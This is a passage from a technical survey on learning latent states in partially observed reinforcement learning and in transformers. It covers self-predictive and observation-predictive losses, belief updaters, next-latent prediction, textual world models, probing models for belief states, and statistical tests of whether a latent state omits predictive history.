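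Only the third experiment involves histories. MiniGrid is a collection of small gridworlds in which the agent sees only a 7 by 7 patch, described by 147 numbers, and receives a reward only when it completes the task. Ni and colleagues added their losses to R2D2, a Q-learning agent with a recurrent encoder, and tested it on 20 tasks with 9 seeds each. The observation-predictive agent learned fastest on average, followed by the self-predictive agent and then the value-only agent. MiniGrid's observations are clean, fairly small and deterministic given the history, so predicting them is feasible and gives the encoder something to learn before the first reward.

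They also compared end-to-end training with phased training, in which the encoder learns only from reward and latent (or observation) predictions, not from the value loss. End-to-end training did at least as well with either kind of prediction, and much better with latent prediction. This experimental result agrees with the theorem that values can replace a reward model. It also fits the point about sparse rewards, since nearly all reward targets in phased training are zero.

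The linear theorem doesn't fully explain the ranks in MiniGrid. It treats the two kinds of stop-gradient, EMA and detached targets, the same. But EMA targets kept the rank close to its initial value, while detached targets lost rank during training, though less than targets with gradients. R2D2 without any prediction loss also lost rank, so the latent prediction loss isn't the only cause of collapse.

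Ni and colleagues recommend self-prediction for noisy tasks and observation prediction for tasks with sparse rewards. Their experiments didn't include images, and they don't prove convergence for the combined losses.

### Learning a belief update

The Wasserstein Belief Updater takes a different route to a latent state with guarantees. Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2024), in *The Wasserstein Believer*, assume that the agent can see the true hidden state during training, though not afterward. A simulator can supply it, and so can extra sensors in a laboratory. The method trains three components in turn:

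1. A latent model of the environment. An encoder maps the true state and observation to a latent state, and other networks learn its transitions, its rewards and the observation it produces.
2. A belief network that takes the old belief over latent states, the action and the new observation and returns the new belief.
3. A policy that sees only the parameters of this belief.

Given the latent model, Bayes' rule defines the correct new belief, but computing it requires a sum over all latent states, so the belief network learns to approximate it. The theory uses the Wasserstein distance to measure the network's error, but this distance is hard to minimize, so training minimizes the KL divergence instead. The KL divergence bounds the Wasserstein distance only in the limit where the latent states become discrete.

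The belief network satisfies Rec by construction, and the latent model predicts rewards and observations, so the method aims to learn an observation-predictive encoder. The belief network receives no gradients from the policy, and none of the gradients from later time steps that a recurrent agent relies on.

Avalos and colleagues bound the average difference between a latent policy's real value and its value in the latent model by $L/(1-\gamma)$, where

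$$L = L_R + L_R' + R_{\max}L_\tau + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\big(L_P + L_P' + L_\tau + L_O\big).$$

$L_R$, $L_P$ and $L_O$ are the model's errors in rewards, transitions and observations. $L_\tau$ is the error of the belief network, and the primed terms measure how much rewards and transitions differ between the true latent state and one drawn from the belief. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, if each of the six errors is 0.001, the bound is 0.39, while values can reach 10.

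The average is over the histories that the policy visits. By a second theorem, histories with similar beliefs have similar optimal values, up to an error term divided by how often the optimal policy visits each history. This division makes the term a thousand times larger for a history that makes up a thousandth of all visits, so the guarantee is informative for common histories but weak for rare ones.

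In experiments with five runs per method, the belief agent was the only one that learned to name the suit of a card it had seen eight steps earlier. It also earned the most reward in a version of Space Invaders that hid the aliens' direction of movement. A recurrent agent learned faster on a cart-pole task with hidden velocities, where the previous observation is nearly enough, but the belief agent eventually caught up. The comparison favors the belief agent in one respect, because the other methods never see the true state.

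### What later work has confirmed

Researchers still need to guard against collapse. *VPFlow* (2026) describes self-predictive methods as relying on stop-gradients, slowly moving target encoders or explicit regularizers. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) uses a moving-average target for agents that learn from a continuous stream of data. LeWM uses its Gaussian regularizer, and *Geometry of Uncertainty* (Reichlin, Pacciarelli and colleagues, 2026) pushes randomly chosen latent states apart. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that language models that predict their own next latent state can also need protection against collapse.

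The ranking from MiniGrid has not held in general. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) replaced the reconstruction loss of DreamerV3, a widely used world-model agent, with a loss for predicting an encoding of the next image. The new agent, NE-Dreamer, scored substantially higher than DreamerV3 on each of four first-person navigation tasks that require memory, with equal model sizes, 50 million steps and 5 seeds. Most of the gain disappeared when they trained NE-Dreamer to match the encoding of the current image instead of the next one. On standard control tasks, where little is hidden, the two agents performed about equally.

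NE-Dreamer's target encodes only the next image, so its loss resembles OP with a compressed observation and isn't a pure case of ZP. If the agent's state predicted that encoding as well as the whole history does, ZP would follow by the same argument as for OP and Rec, because the agent updates its state from the old state, the action and the new encoding. Minimizing the loss doesn't require this, because the loss matches correlations instead of full distributions, and the prediction network also receives earlier latent states, so the current one needn't contain all the information used for the prediction. A separate KL loss, which DreamerV3 also has, trains the recurrent state to predict part of the latent state.

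The results are compatible with Ni and colleagues' experiments if the important difference is in the observations. Predicting 147 clean numbers helps train an encoder, while reconstructing an image uses capacity on textures and backgrounds. In that case, sparse reward alone is a poor reason to choose observation prediction. NE-Dreamer also weakens the case for end-to-end training, since its world model learns from rewards and predictions without a value loss.

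The two kinds of prediction also seem to put different information into the latent states. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) combines them and also tests variants that use only one. The researchers trained separate networks to recover a robot's joint positions and velocities from the latent states. Latent prediction alone tended to give better estimates of the current physical state, while observation prediction alone generally gave better estimates of the next physical state after an action.

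The benefit over learning from values alone varies by task. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a latent prediction loss was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. *Decoupled Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction for Discrete Grids* (Xiao, Chang and Du, 2025) applied the DeepMDP losses to a recurrent encoder of 15-step histories. The final score rose from 90 to 101 in a partially observed gridworld where the agent collects items, but only from 5.22 to 5.32 in another where it must find the right key. Training oscillated more in the collection task when the agent couldn't see the whole map, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the missing information.

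In some tasks the encoder doesn't learn what it needs from either rewards or predictions. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) studied agents that steer a hidden finite automaton. At each step, either the agent picks a symbol or the environment draws one at random, and the only reward comes at the end. In the parity task, the agent earns 1 if the total number of 1s is even. This takes only one bit of memory, and a recurrent network learned to track that bit perfectly when Allchin trained it on the correct answers.

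Networks trained on reward learned the same parity bit only partly or not at all. A2C, a simple policy-gradient method, performed no better than random play even with five times the training, and a linear classifier could not read the parity from its network. PPO, a stronger method, reached about 80% of the best possible success rate, compared with 67% for random play, but its network still tracked the parity poorly. Allchin found that networks usually failed to learn the state when no symbol leads two different states to the same next state, with failures on 86 of 103 such automata in a held-out test.

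Predicting symbols doesn't help on parity because the environment's symbols are coin tosses, which a constant encoder predicts as well as any other. ZP doesn't help either. The theorem that values and ZP yield RP still holds, but it assumes correct values, which the agent never finds.

Allchin then added an observation channel to a five-state counter task. The channel revealed the state 10% of the time and was noise otherwise. When the channel was pure noise, a classifier read the state from the network with an accuracy 14 percentage points above guessing the most common state. The hints raised this margin to 38 points, and adding a loss for predicting the channel's next symbol raised it to 47. The prediction loss raised success only from 90% to 93% of the optimum on episodes of the training length, but from 61% to 80% on much longer ones.

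## Do transformers and text-based world models form such states?

Unlike recurrent networks, transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) don't have Rec built in. At every position, a transformer's attention layers can look up any earlier token (a word or part of a word), and its last layer only has to produce a vector that predicts the next token. Training for next-token prediction therefore optimizes for OP but not Rec.

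In the delayed bet (Example 3 above), such a vector needn't contain the bit while the next observation is a blank screen, because the transformer can look it up again later. All the stored activations together satisfy Rec, since each new token only adds to them. But they grow with the history, so they don't compress it, and a planner or value function that receives only the latest vector can't use them.

 

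One remedy is to restore the recursion. *Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a robot controller whose transformer reads a fixed window of recent frames and a token that carries the previous belief. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* presents a method called NextLat, which instead changes the training loss and keeps the architecture the same.

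### Next-latent prediction

Let $x_t$ be the token at step $t$ and $z_t$ the transformer's last-layer vector after reading it. NextLat adds a small network $g$ that predicts the next vector from the current one and the new token. The loss is

$$-\log p(x_{t+1} \mid z_t) \;+\; \lambda_1\, \ell\big(g(z_t,x_{t+1}),\, \bar z_{t+1}\big) \;+\; \lambda_2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid \bar z_{t+1}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid g(z_t,x_{t+1}))\big),$$

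where $\ell$ is a smoothed absolute error and the bar marks a stop-gradient target. The last term asks the predicted vector to give the same next-token probabilities as the real one. Training can also apply $g$ several times in a row, up to a chosen horizon. The transformer doesn't need $g$ to generate text afterward.

Because $g$ takes the new token as an input, the history and that token fully determine its target, so the double-sampling problem doesn't arise. If $g$ is flexible enough, any remaining error means $z_{t+1}$ contains information that $z_t$ and the new token don't determine.

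The theorem behind the method assumes that training reaches its ideal end point. Then $z_t$ predicts the next token as well as the history does (OP), and $z_t$ and $x_{t+1}$ determine $z_{t+1}$ (Rec). As with causal states, these two conditions imply that $z_t$ predicts the rest of the sequence as well as the history does. A prediction horizon of one step is enough for this result.

The paper calls such a vector a belief state, although it needn't be a distribution over hidden states. It needn't be compact either, because a vector that stores every token so far also satisfies both conditions. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether NextLat compresses the history.

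### Histories that lead to the same intersection

Vafa and coauthors introduced a test for such states in 2024. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi rides through Manhattan, where the street map acts as a finite automaton with intersections as states. Two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination should get the same continuation. A model's sequence compression is the share of such pairs that it continues identically.

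The NextLat paper compares four models trained on 91 million random rides. One predicted only the next token. Two others predicted several future tokens, one with separate outputs (MTP) and the other jointly (JTP). All four chose a legal next turn every time on ordinary test routes, but they differed on the other measures. In the table, effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions the latent vectors use.

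| Training | Valid routes between new endpoints | Valid routes after forced detours | Sequence compression | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 85% | 65% | 160 |
| MTP | 98.1% | 95% | 64% | 58 |
| JTP | 97.1% | 87% | 32% | 216 |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 95% | 71% | 53 |

The next-token model treated about a third of the equivalent pairs differently, even though it scored perfectly on single turns. NextLat reduced this share only to 29%. Low rank is a poor substitute for the direct test, since MTP has nearly the same rank as NextLat but merges no more histories than the next-token model.

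Sequence compression compares outputs, so it doesn't show whether the latent vectors agree. A model that continued every history in the same way would score 100%, so the measure should be paired with a check that the continuations are valid.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests validity by searching for adversarial sequences, which are legal histories after which the model makes an illegal move. A model is called sound if no such sequence exists. A sound model doesn't have to merge histories that lead to the same state, because it can choose a different legal move after each one.

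### What next-latent prediction improves

In Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target, the next-token model solved 33.1% of the problems. With a horizon of one, NextLat solved 54.8% and MTP solved 39.2%. With a horizon of eight, they solved 58.7% and 57.3%. Most of NextLat's gain came from predicting the latent vector, since that term alone reached 50.7%, compared with 38.2% for the KL term alone.

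A test on permutations gives the most direct evidence of a usable recursion. The model reads a sequence of even permutations of five objects and has to track their product, which takes 60 latent states. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 12 permutations. The transformer failed on longer sequences, but the small network $g$, started from the transformer's first vector and run by itself, was still more than 95% accurate at length 36. So $g$ had learned an update rule that the transformer didn't apply.

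NextLat's benefits for ordinary language are small so far. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, the average score on multiple-choice benchmarks rose from 58.82% to 59.21%, while next-token prediction became slightly worse. The clearest gain was in speed. NextLat generated text up to 3.3 times as fast by drafting several tokens with $g$ and checking them with the transformer.

*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) has since adopted the one-step version. Shi, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models*, report that errors build up when $g$ runs for many steps, and add a more abstract latent state to reduce them. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting token loss, latent loss and rank together, because a collapsed latent state also has a low latent loss.

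### Strict and leaky world models

A text-based world model predicts what an agent will read after an action, such as a command in a text adventure. Some of these models, including *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), predict the next observation from the whole interaction history and have no separate latent state. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, compare this stateless design with two that write a latent state as text, for example as a list of facts such as "the apple is in the fridge":

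- In a leaky design, the model writes a state $z$ but predicts from $z$, the history and the action.
- In a strict design, the model writes $z$ from the history, then predicts the next state from $z$ and the action, and the next observation from that state and the action. After writing $z$, it has no access to the history.

Accurate predictions from a leaky model are not evidence that $z$ contains useful information, because the model could write the same word after every history and predict from the history itself. A strict model can't go back to the history, so a constant state would make its predictions inaccurate wherever the history matters.

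Gao and colleagues call the strict state identifiable, meaning that its quality can be tested through prediction. Many different states can pass this test, including a full copy of the history. Their first proposition is that if a strict model's predictions are exactly right for every history and action, its state satisfies OP.

This is true if the encoder always writes the same state for the same history, but the proposition also covers random encoders, for which it fails. In a counterexample that is not from the paper, the next observation is "heads" with probability 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another. The encoder writes A with probability 0.8 after the first history and 0.2 after the second, and otherwise writes B. The decoder turns A into "heads" and B into "tails". The model's overall predictions are exactly right, but both histories can produce A, and given A, the chance of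 heads is still 0.8 or 0.2 depending on the history.

A bound in the paper's appendix avoids the problem by scoring the prediction from each sampled state separately. If $\epsilon$ is the average KL divergence between the true distribution of the next observation and that prediction, then

$$I(o'; h \mid z, a) \le \epsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the information about the next observation that remains in the history once the state is known. A large $\epsilon$ does not show that the state is missing this information, because a bad decoder can make $\epsilon$ large even when the state is perfect.

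One-step observation prediction (OP) does not solve the problem of the delayed bet, and Gao and colleagues note that predictions over several steps also require an accurate transition model.

### Training and testing textual states

Gradients can't pass through written text, so Gao and colleagues use reinforcement learning. For each history, the model samples several states, several next states from each state, and several observations from each next state. Each predicted observation receives a reward for its correct facts, and each state and next state receives the average reward of its branches. Further rewards discourage repetition and facts that don't affect the prediction.

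The experiments use two simulated text environments, TextWorld and ScienceWorld, whose programs record the true facts. Results are reported as F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted facts that are correct with the share of true facts that the model found. On TextWorld's most complex observations, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.614 for observations with the strict design and 0.633 with the leaky one. Its states scored 0.329 with the strict design and 0.271 with the leaky one. The strict design thus produced more informative states while predicting observations about as accurately.

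The largest one-step improvement in the states, 57%, is harder to interpret because it comes from the most complex ScienceWorld observations, where the strict model also predicted observations about twice as well as the leaky one (0.728 against 0.356).

Over nine predicted steps in TextWorld, the strict state scored 0.210 and the leaky one 0.106. Gao and colleagues explain the advantage with a recursion for the error $e_m$ after $m$ steps,

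$$e_{m+1} \le L e_m + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the new error at each step. At $L = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the error bound settles at 0.1. But the strict design doesn't guarantee $L < 1$, as the paper acknowledges. If the state contains a wrong fact that never changes, such as the first color in the T-maze, an accurate transition model copies the mistake forward.

### Longer horizons in text

*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the history only through a textual state and avoids feeding predicted states back into it. In one pass, the model takes the state and the next $k$ actions and writes a short list of edits for each action. A program applies the edits and copies the rest of the state. Training rewards the model for predicting intermediate observations accurately and for improving on predictions made from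 the raw history.

The model was compared with recursive designs, which predict one step at a time, and direct designs, which predict the final step without predicting the ones in between. The environments were ScienceWorld, CEO-Bench's simulated company, and Jericho's text adventures. Each table cell gives the results after one step and after ten.

| Model | ScienceWorld, fact F1 × 100 | CEO-Bench, score | Jericho, error in game score |
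|---|---|---|---|
| History, recursive | 94.5 / 73.7 | 92.5 / 70.3 | 0.22 / 1.87 |
| History, direct | 97.0 / 79.6 | 89.0 / 74.8 | 0.25 / 2.31 |
| Textual state, recursive | 93.3 / 85.4 | 92.2 / 72.2 | 2.59 / 3.58 |
| Textual state, direct | 91.5 / 87.8 | 92.3 / 78.5 | 1.93 / 2.57 |
| Textual state, edits | 96.4 / 89.4 | 93.8 / 81.7 | 1.28 / 1.64 |

The edit-based model performs best after ten steps in all three environments. After one step in Jericho, however, its error is almost six times that of the recursive model that reads the history. Either the textual state omits information about the game score, or the later stages do not use it.

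The results are weak evidence for a Markov latent state, because the edit-based model never has to continue from a state it predicted. The recursive model with a textual state does, and it performs worse. When Wang and colleagues inserted a false weekly loss of $5,000 into the CEO-Bench state, the recursive model lost 11.1 points on average and the edit-based model lost only 1.7. They present this as robustness to errors, but it also means that the edit-based model made little use of a relevant statement in its only source of information about the past.

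### What VJEPA proves and what it assumes

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) predict encodings of missing or future data instead of the data themselves. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) replaces the usual single prediction with a probability distribution and argues that the resulting latent state can serve as an information state for optimal control.

The main theorem assumes that the latent state is already sufficient and concludes that some optimal policy depends only on that state. Huang acknowledges that it doesn't show that training produces such a state. For that step, he assumes that a true information state exists, that the encoder and predictor are flexible enough to represent it and its transitions, and that training comes close to a global optimum over many prediction horizons.

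The theorem needs a stronger premise than the one it states. It counts a latent state as sufficient if the state predicts total cost as well as the history does for every fixed sequence of future actions. This is too weak because an agent that learns something later can adjust its actions and do better than any fixed sequence.

The following counterexample is not from the paper. An agent learns from its first observation whether it will see a hidden fair bit at step 2. It can take a guaranteed reward of 0.7 now, or wait and earn 1 if it guesses the bit correctly. Every fixed plan that waits wins half the time regardless of the first observation, so the definition allows the first latent state to omit that observation. But the agent should wait only if it will see the bit. An agent that uses the first observation earns 0.85 on average, compared with at most 0.75 for one that can't.

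The theorem does hold under Huang's earlier condition that the latent state predicts all future latent states just as well as the history does and that the latent states determine the costs. This condition amounts to ZP and RP. It rules out the example because the announcement helps to predict the second latent state.

The encoder in these definitions also reads only observations, not past actions, so it can't be sufficient in general, for example when observations arrive late.

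Huang's experiment uses a linear system without actions or rewards, so it doesn't test control. Strong but partly predictable noise obscures the four signal dimensions. At the highest noise level, a linear readout explained 87% of the signal's variance for VJEPA, 93% for an ordinary JEPA, and 50% for a model that reconstructs its input.

### Reading beliefs from activations

Researchers can also look for belief states in models that weren't explicitly trained to represent them. In 2024, Shai and coauthors trained a small transformer on Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three hidden states, and found that a linear function of the transformer's activations gave the correct belief almost perfectly. If the exact belief can be read from a vector, that vector is enough to predict the future, but it may also contain much other information, so it need not be a compact or Markov state.

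Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for these belief states in six open language models that had not been trained on such data. Each model read 20,000 tokens from one of 40 hidden Markov models. A linear readout at the best layer explained 83% to 99% of the variance in the beliefs at held-out positions, and almost none when the beliefs were shuffled.

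Experiments on the Mess3 process can't show whether a model tracks beliefs or only next-token probabilities, because each is a linear function of the other. Balcells and colleagues therefore designed three other families of processes. In two of them, the beliefs could be recovered more accurately from the model's activations than from the true next-token probabilities. In the third, the result depended on the parameters.

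Other controls weaken the main results. The readout remained surprisingly accurate in three of the four families when the models read sequences without long-range structure, so recent tokens explain part of its accuracy. The models' own predictions were also less impressive than the readouts. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a predictor that uses only the last three to five tokens.

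The evidence from more natural text is weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write text while one of eight hidden settings influenced each token. The settings formed a ring, and the active one occasionally moved to a neighbor. A readout from a small transformer trained on this text explained 49% of the variance in the ideal belief about the active setting. On the same documents, a readout from a control model explained 41%, even though the control's training text had jumped between settings at random. Most of the explained variance therefore doesn't depend on the model having learned how the setting moves.

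A transformer tracking several independent processes can save space by keeping a separate belief about each. For five processes with three states each, a joint belief takes 242 numbers, while separate beliefs take only 10 in total. According to Jerpelea's summary, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers do separate their beliefs this way, keeping each in a nearly separate part of the activations.

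A probe can read a belief from a model's activations even though the model may not use it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) re-examines the Mess3 transformer and warns that probes fitted without regularization tend to favor directions that fail under intervention. Balcells and colleagues intervened using a separate map from beliefs to activations. When they replaced the belief at the last ten positions, the next-token predictions moved toward those implied by the new belief. Random beliefs had no such effect.

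However, the belief includes the next-token probabilities, so this shift could come from that part alone. Balcells and colleagues also changed the belief without changing the next-token probabilities, and the change carried through to later layers. They leave open whether it affects predictions beyond the current token, since a transformer could instead recompute that part of the belief from the history.

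*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) tests transitions more directly. It groups a transformer's activations into discrete states, then checks whether these states have a consistent transition structure on new sequences and whether intervening on a state has the predicted effect. It compares the results with those from an untrained transformer, since some apparent structure can come from the input alone.

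## How can one test whether the latent state leaves out predictive history?

RP, ZP and ZM each state that some extra information does not improve a prediction. One can test such a statement by giving that information to a predictor and measuring whether its predictions improve. (The λ-discrepancy, another diagnostic, compares value estimates instead.)

### Comparing two predictors

To test ZP, freeze the encoder and train two predictors of the next latent state. One receives the latent state and the action, and the other also receives the history. Then compare their log losses on held-out data. The log loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If both predictors are perfect, the gap between their losses is

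$$H(z' \mid z,a) - H(z' \mid h,a) = I(z'; h \mid z,a),$$

the conditional mutual information between the next latent state and the history. It is zero exactly when ZP holds for the histories and actions that occur in the data.

RP concerns only the expected reward, so the reward test should use squared error. The gap between two perfect predictors is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[r \mid h,a] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid z,a])^2\big].$$

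Log loss would also count differences between reward distributions with the same mean, which RP allows.

To test ZM, the second predictor receives only the earlier latent states and actions in addition to the current ones. The hidden-coin example (Example 2 above), in which the encoder discards the coin toss that determines the next latent state, shows how much this matters. If the agent acts at random, perfect predictors have these losses:

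| Inputs of the predictor | Log loss in nats |
|---|---|
| Latent state and action | 0.693 |
| The same, with past latent states and actions | 0.693 |
| The same, with the full history | 0 |

The encoder passes the ZM test but fails the ZP test by the largest possible margin for a binary outcome. No latent state records the coin, so a list of past latent states can't contain it.

Real predictors are imperfect, so the measured gap is

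$$I(z'; h \mid z,a) + e_1 - e_2,$$

where $e_1$ is the excess loss of the predictor without the history and $e_2$ that of the predictor with it. If the predictor with the history is too weak, $e_2$ can hide a real violation. In the hidden-coin example, a linear regression on the coin and the action always predicts one half, because neither is correlated with the next latent state on its own. It misses the violation entirely, although adding the product of the two as an input would make its predictions perfect. A pass therefore means only that this class of predictors found nothing in these data.

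If the predictor without the history is too weak, $e_1$ can wrongly indicate that the latent state leaves out predictive history. Huang (2026), in *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model*, trains two auxiliary models to predict the errors of an existing transition model, one from the current latent state and one from both the current and earlier latent states. The first can correct a badly fitted transition, so any further improvement from the second should come from the earlier states. Huang recommends giving the two models comparable capacity and regularization.

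Huang tried a simplified version of the test on a random sequence of bits in which each bit depends on the two before it. The latent state was the last one, two or three bits, and the second predictor also received the previous latent state. Adding the previous state reduced the mean squared error by 0.114 for the one-bit state, but changed it by less than 0.0001 for the two-bit and three-bit states. The test therefore showed that the one-bit encoder kept too little, but it could not show that the three-bit encoder kept more than it needed.

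The exact losses agree with the formula. A perfect predictor of the next bit has a loss of 0.659 nats given one bit and 0.398 given two or three, so the one-bit encoder leaves out 0.261 nats. This is a test of the ZM type, and it works here because the missing bit was the previous latent state.

### Why the training loss is not enough

A low latent prediction loss doesn't show that ZP holds, and a high one doesn't show that it fails. Even a perfect predictor without the history has a loss of

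$$H(z' \mid h,a) + I(z'; h \mid z,a),$$

which is the sum of the environment's true randomness and the missing information. In the hidden-coin example, the loss of 0.693 consists entirely of missing information. If the latent state instead records a fresh coin toss at every step, as in the double-sampling example, the loss is also 0.693, but all of it is true randomness. Only the comparison with a history predictor separates the two cases.

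An encoder that has collapsed to a constant latent state passes the transition test, because a constant state always satisfies ZP. The reward test catches this collapse only in some cases. In the game where the agent has to match a coin it can see, the constant encoder has a squared reward error of 1/4, while the history predictor has zero error. But if the recorded agent never earned a reward, the constant encoder passes both tests.

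Another disadvantage of squared error for the transition test is that shrinking all the latent states reduces the gap, just as it reduces the training loss. Shrinking them doesn't change the conditional mutual information.

### A practical procedure

These points suggest the following procedure:

1. Collect episodes with varied actions. In the hidden-coin example, both predictors have zero loss on the expert's data, so the encoder passes. If the agent picks the expert's action 90% of the time, the gap is 0.325 nats. For the ZM test, the actions should come from a latent policy.
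2. Divide the data by whole episodes. Use one part to train the encoder, one to fit the predictors and one to measure the gap. Steps from the same episode share most of their history, so a split by individual steps would let a predictor recognize episodes it has already seen.
3. Fit both predictors with the same architecture and the same tuning effort. To keep the number of inputs equal, give the first predictor the history of a randomly chosen other episode.
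4. Check that the test can find a violation of known size.
5. Compute the gap on the held-out episodes, then repeat the calculation many times on random resamples of whole episodes. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval. Resampling single steps would make the interval too narrow, because successive steps are not independent.
6. Repeat the test for several horizons, predicting the latent state $k$ steps ahead from the current one and the next $k$ actions.
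7. Run the reward test on the same episodes.

For step 4, *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes how to turn an ordinary MDP into a task with a chosen dependence on the past. One construction combines successive states, for example by adding them. If the agent sees the running sum of all states so far, it needs the last two observations to recover the current state, which it does by subtracting the previous sum from the latest one. The full history still determines the original state, whereas hiding part of the observation, the more common way to create such a task, can permanently destroy information.

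Step 6 matters most when the target is an observation, because one-step OP doesn't guarantee multi-step OP. Exact ZP extends to every horizon, but small violations can add up. In multi-step tests, the actions after the first must be random or come from a latent policy. An action that depends on the raw history can reveal an intermediate latent state to someone who knows that history, causing a false alarm even if ZP holds.

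The gaps also give estimates of the errors $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ in the bounds on lost reward. By Pinsker's inequality, if the log-loss gap is $G$ nats, the average total variation distance between the predictions with and without the history is at most $\sqrt{G/2}$. For the hidden coin, this bound is 0.59 and the true distance is 0.5. The square root of the reward gap is the root-mean-square reward error, which is 0.5 for the constant encoder in the coin-matching game.

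Detecting small errors requires a lot of data. To support the value $\delta = 0.02$ from the earlier worked case, the gap must be below 0.0008 nats. Even with perfect predictors, distinguishing a gap of that size from zero takes about 10,000 independent steps.

These are averages over the data, whereas Subramanian and colleagues' bounds require the worst case over all histories. An encoder that fails as badly as in the hidden-coin example, but on only one step in a thousand, has an average gap of just 0.0007 nats. The gap is therefore worth computing separately for each latent state and action, or for groups of similar ones. Mustakim and Lehnert's bound uses averages, but not over the visits made by the policy that gathered the data.

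### Formal tests of the Markov property

A formal hypothesis test also limits the rate of false alarms, usually to 5%. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) develops such a test for recorded decisions. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) explains that test and a later version by Zhou and coauthors.

The test looks for a relation between two prediction errors. One is the error in predicting an observation from the step before it. The other is the error in reconstructing an earlier observation and action from the step after them. For any functions $g$ and $f$ and any separation $q \ge 2$, the Markov property implies

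$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(o_{t+q}) - \mathbb{E}[g(o_{t+q}) \mid o_{t+q-1},a_{t+q-1}]\big)\big(f(o_t,a_t) - \mathbb{E}[f(o_t,a_t) \mid o_{t+1},a_{t+1}]\big)\Big] = 0.$$

The forward error averages zero regardless of earlier events, and the backward error depends only on earlier events, so their product averages zero. Including the backward error makes the test less sensitive to a poor forward predictor. If the recorded policy uses only the current observation, the product averages zero as long as either of the two inner expectations is correct.

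The test then works as follows:

1. Split the data into parts. Estimate the two inner expectations on some parts and compute the average product on the others, then exchange their roles. Shi and colleagues use random forests for the estimates, and Zhou and coauthors use a network that generates samples.
2. Repeat this for many separations $q$ and many functions $g$ and $f$, which are waves of different frequencies.
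3. Take the largest absolute result.
4. Simulate how large this maximum would be if the process were Markov, using Gaussian variables with the same covariances. Reject the Markov property if the real maximum exceeds the 95th percentile of the simulated ones.

The test can miss a violation at one separation and detect it at another. Suppose each bit in a sequence is the exclusive or of the two bits before it, and the first two are fair coin tosses. Any two neighboring bits are then independent, and so are bits two steps apart, so the test detects no violation at $q = 2$. But each bit equals the one three steps earlier, which the test detects at $q = 3$. Shi notes that some violations go undetected at every separation and for every pair of functions.

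The same test can select the order of a process, which is the number of recent steps needed to make it Markov. One treats the last $k$ steps as the state, starting with $k = 1$, and increases $k$ by one until the test no longer rejects. If the test still rejects at very high orders, the data probably come from a process with a hidden state.

Shi applies both tests to eight weeks of hourly records from six people with type 1 diabetes. The observations are blood glucose, food intake and exercise, the action is the insulin dose, and the reward penalizes glucose outside the normal range. The table gives the tests' p-values and the estimated return of a policy learned with each order. A p-value below 0.05 means rejection, and less negative returns are better.

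| Order | p-value, Zhou and coauthors | p-value, Shi and colleagues | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | -90.8 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.001 | -57.5 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.003 | -63.8 |
| 4 | 0.240 | 0.097 | -52.6 |
| 5 | 0.243 | 0.084 | -56.2 |
| 8 | 0.485 | 0.069 | -54.9 |

Both tests select order 4, which also gives the best return of the ten orders tried. The evidence that one hour of data is too little is strong. The choice of exactly four is less certain, because the returns vary irregularly with the order and a test can fail to reject because the sample is too small.

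Shi and colleagues applied their test to the tiger problem, a standard task like the treasure problem above but with a tiger behind one of the doors. When the tiger's location was hidden, the test rejected Markov orders 1 to 7 in nearly all simulations with at least 100 episodes. When the observation included the location, the rejection rate mostly stayed within the expected range around 5%.

The distinction is less clear if old observations lose their influence. In the moving treasure example, no finite order is exact, but a test will stop rejecting at some moderate order, which increases with the amount of data.

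One can also run these tests on frozen latent states instead of observations. The only past they use is then earlier latent states and actions, so they test ZM, and the hidden-coin encoder would pass.

### Markov violation scores

An engineer may want to know how serious a violation is, not only whether a hypothesis test detects one. Mysore (2025), in *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a score based on partial correlations, which measure the linear relation between two variables after accounting for others. The score adds up the significant partial correlations between observations two or more steps apart, with more weight on longer separations and smaller p-values. Since p-values shrink as the data grow, scores from runs of different lengths are hard to compare.

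Mysore tested the score on three simple control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a pendulum, and swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot). Removing the angular velocity from the observations of the first two lowered the reward and raised the score. So did adding noise correlated over time. But independent noise could reduce the reward sharply in CartPole while the score stayed near zero. A score near zero does not show that the noisy observations were Markov, because averaging several readings from a noisy sensor usually gives a better estimate than the latest reading alone. The linear score did not detect this value of past readings.

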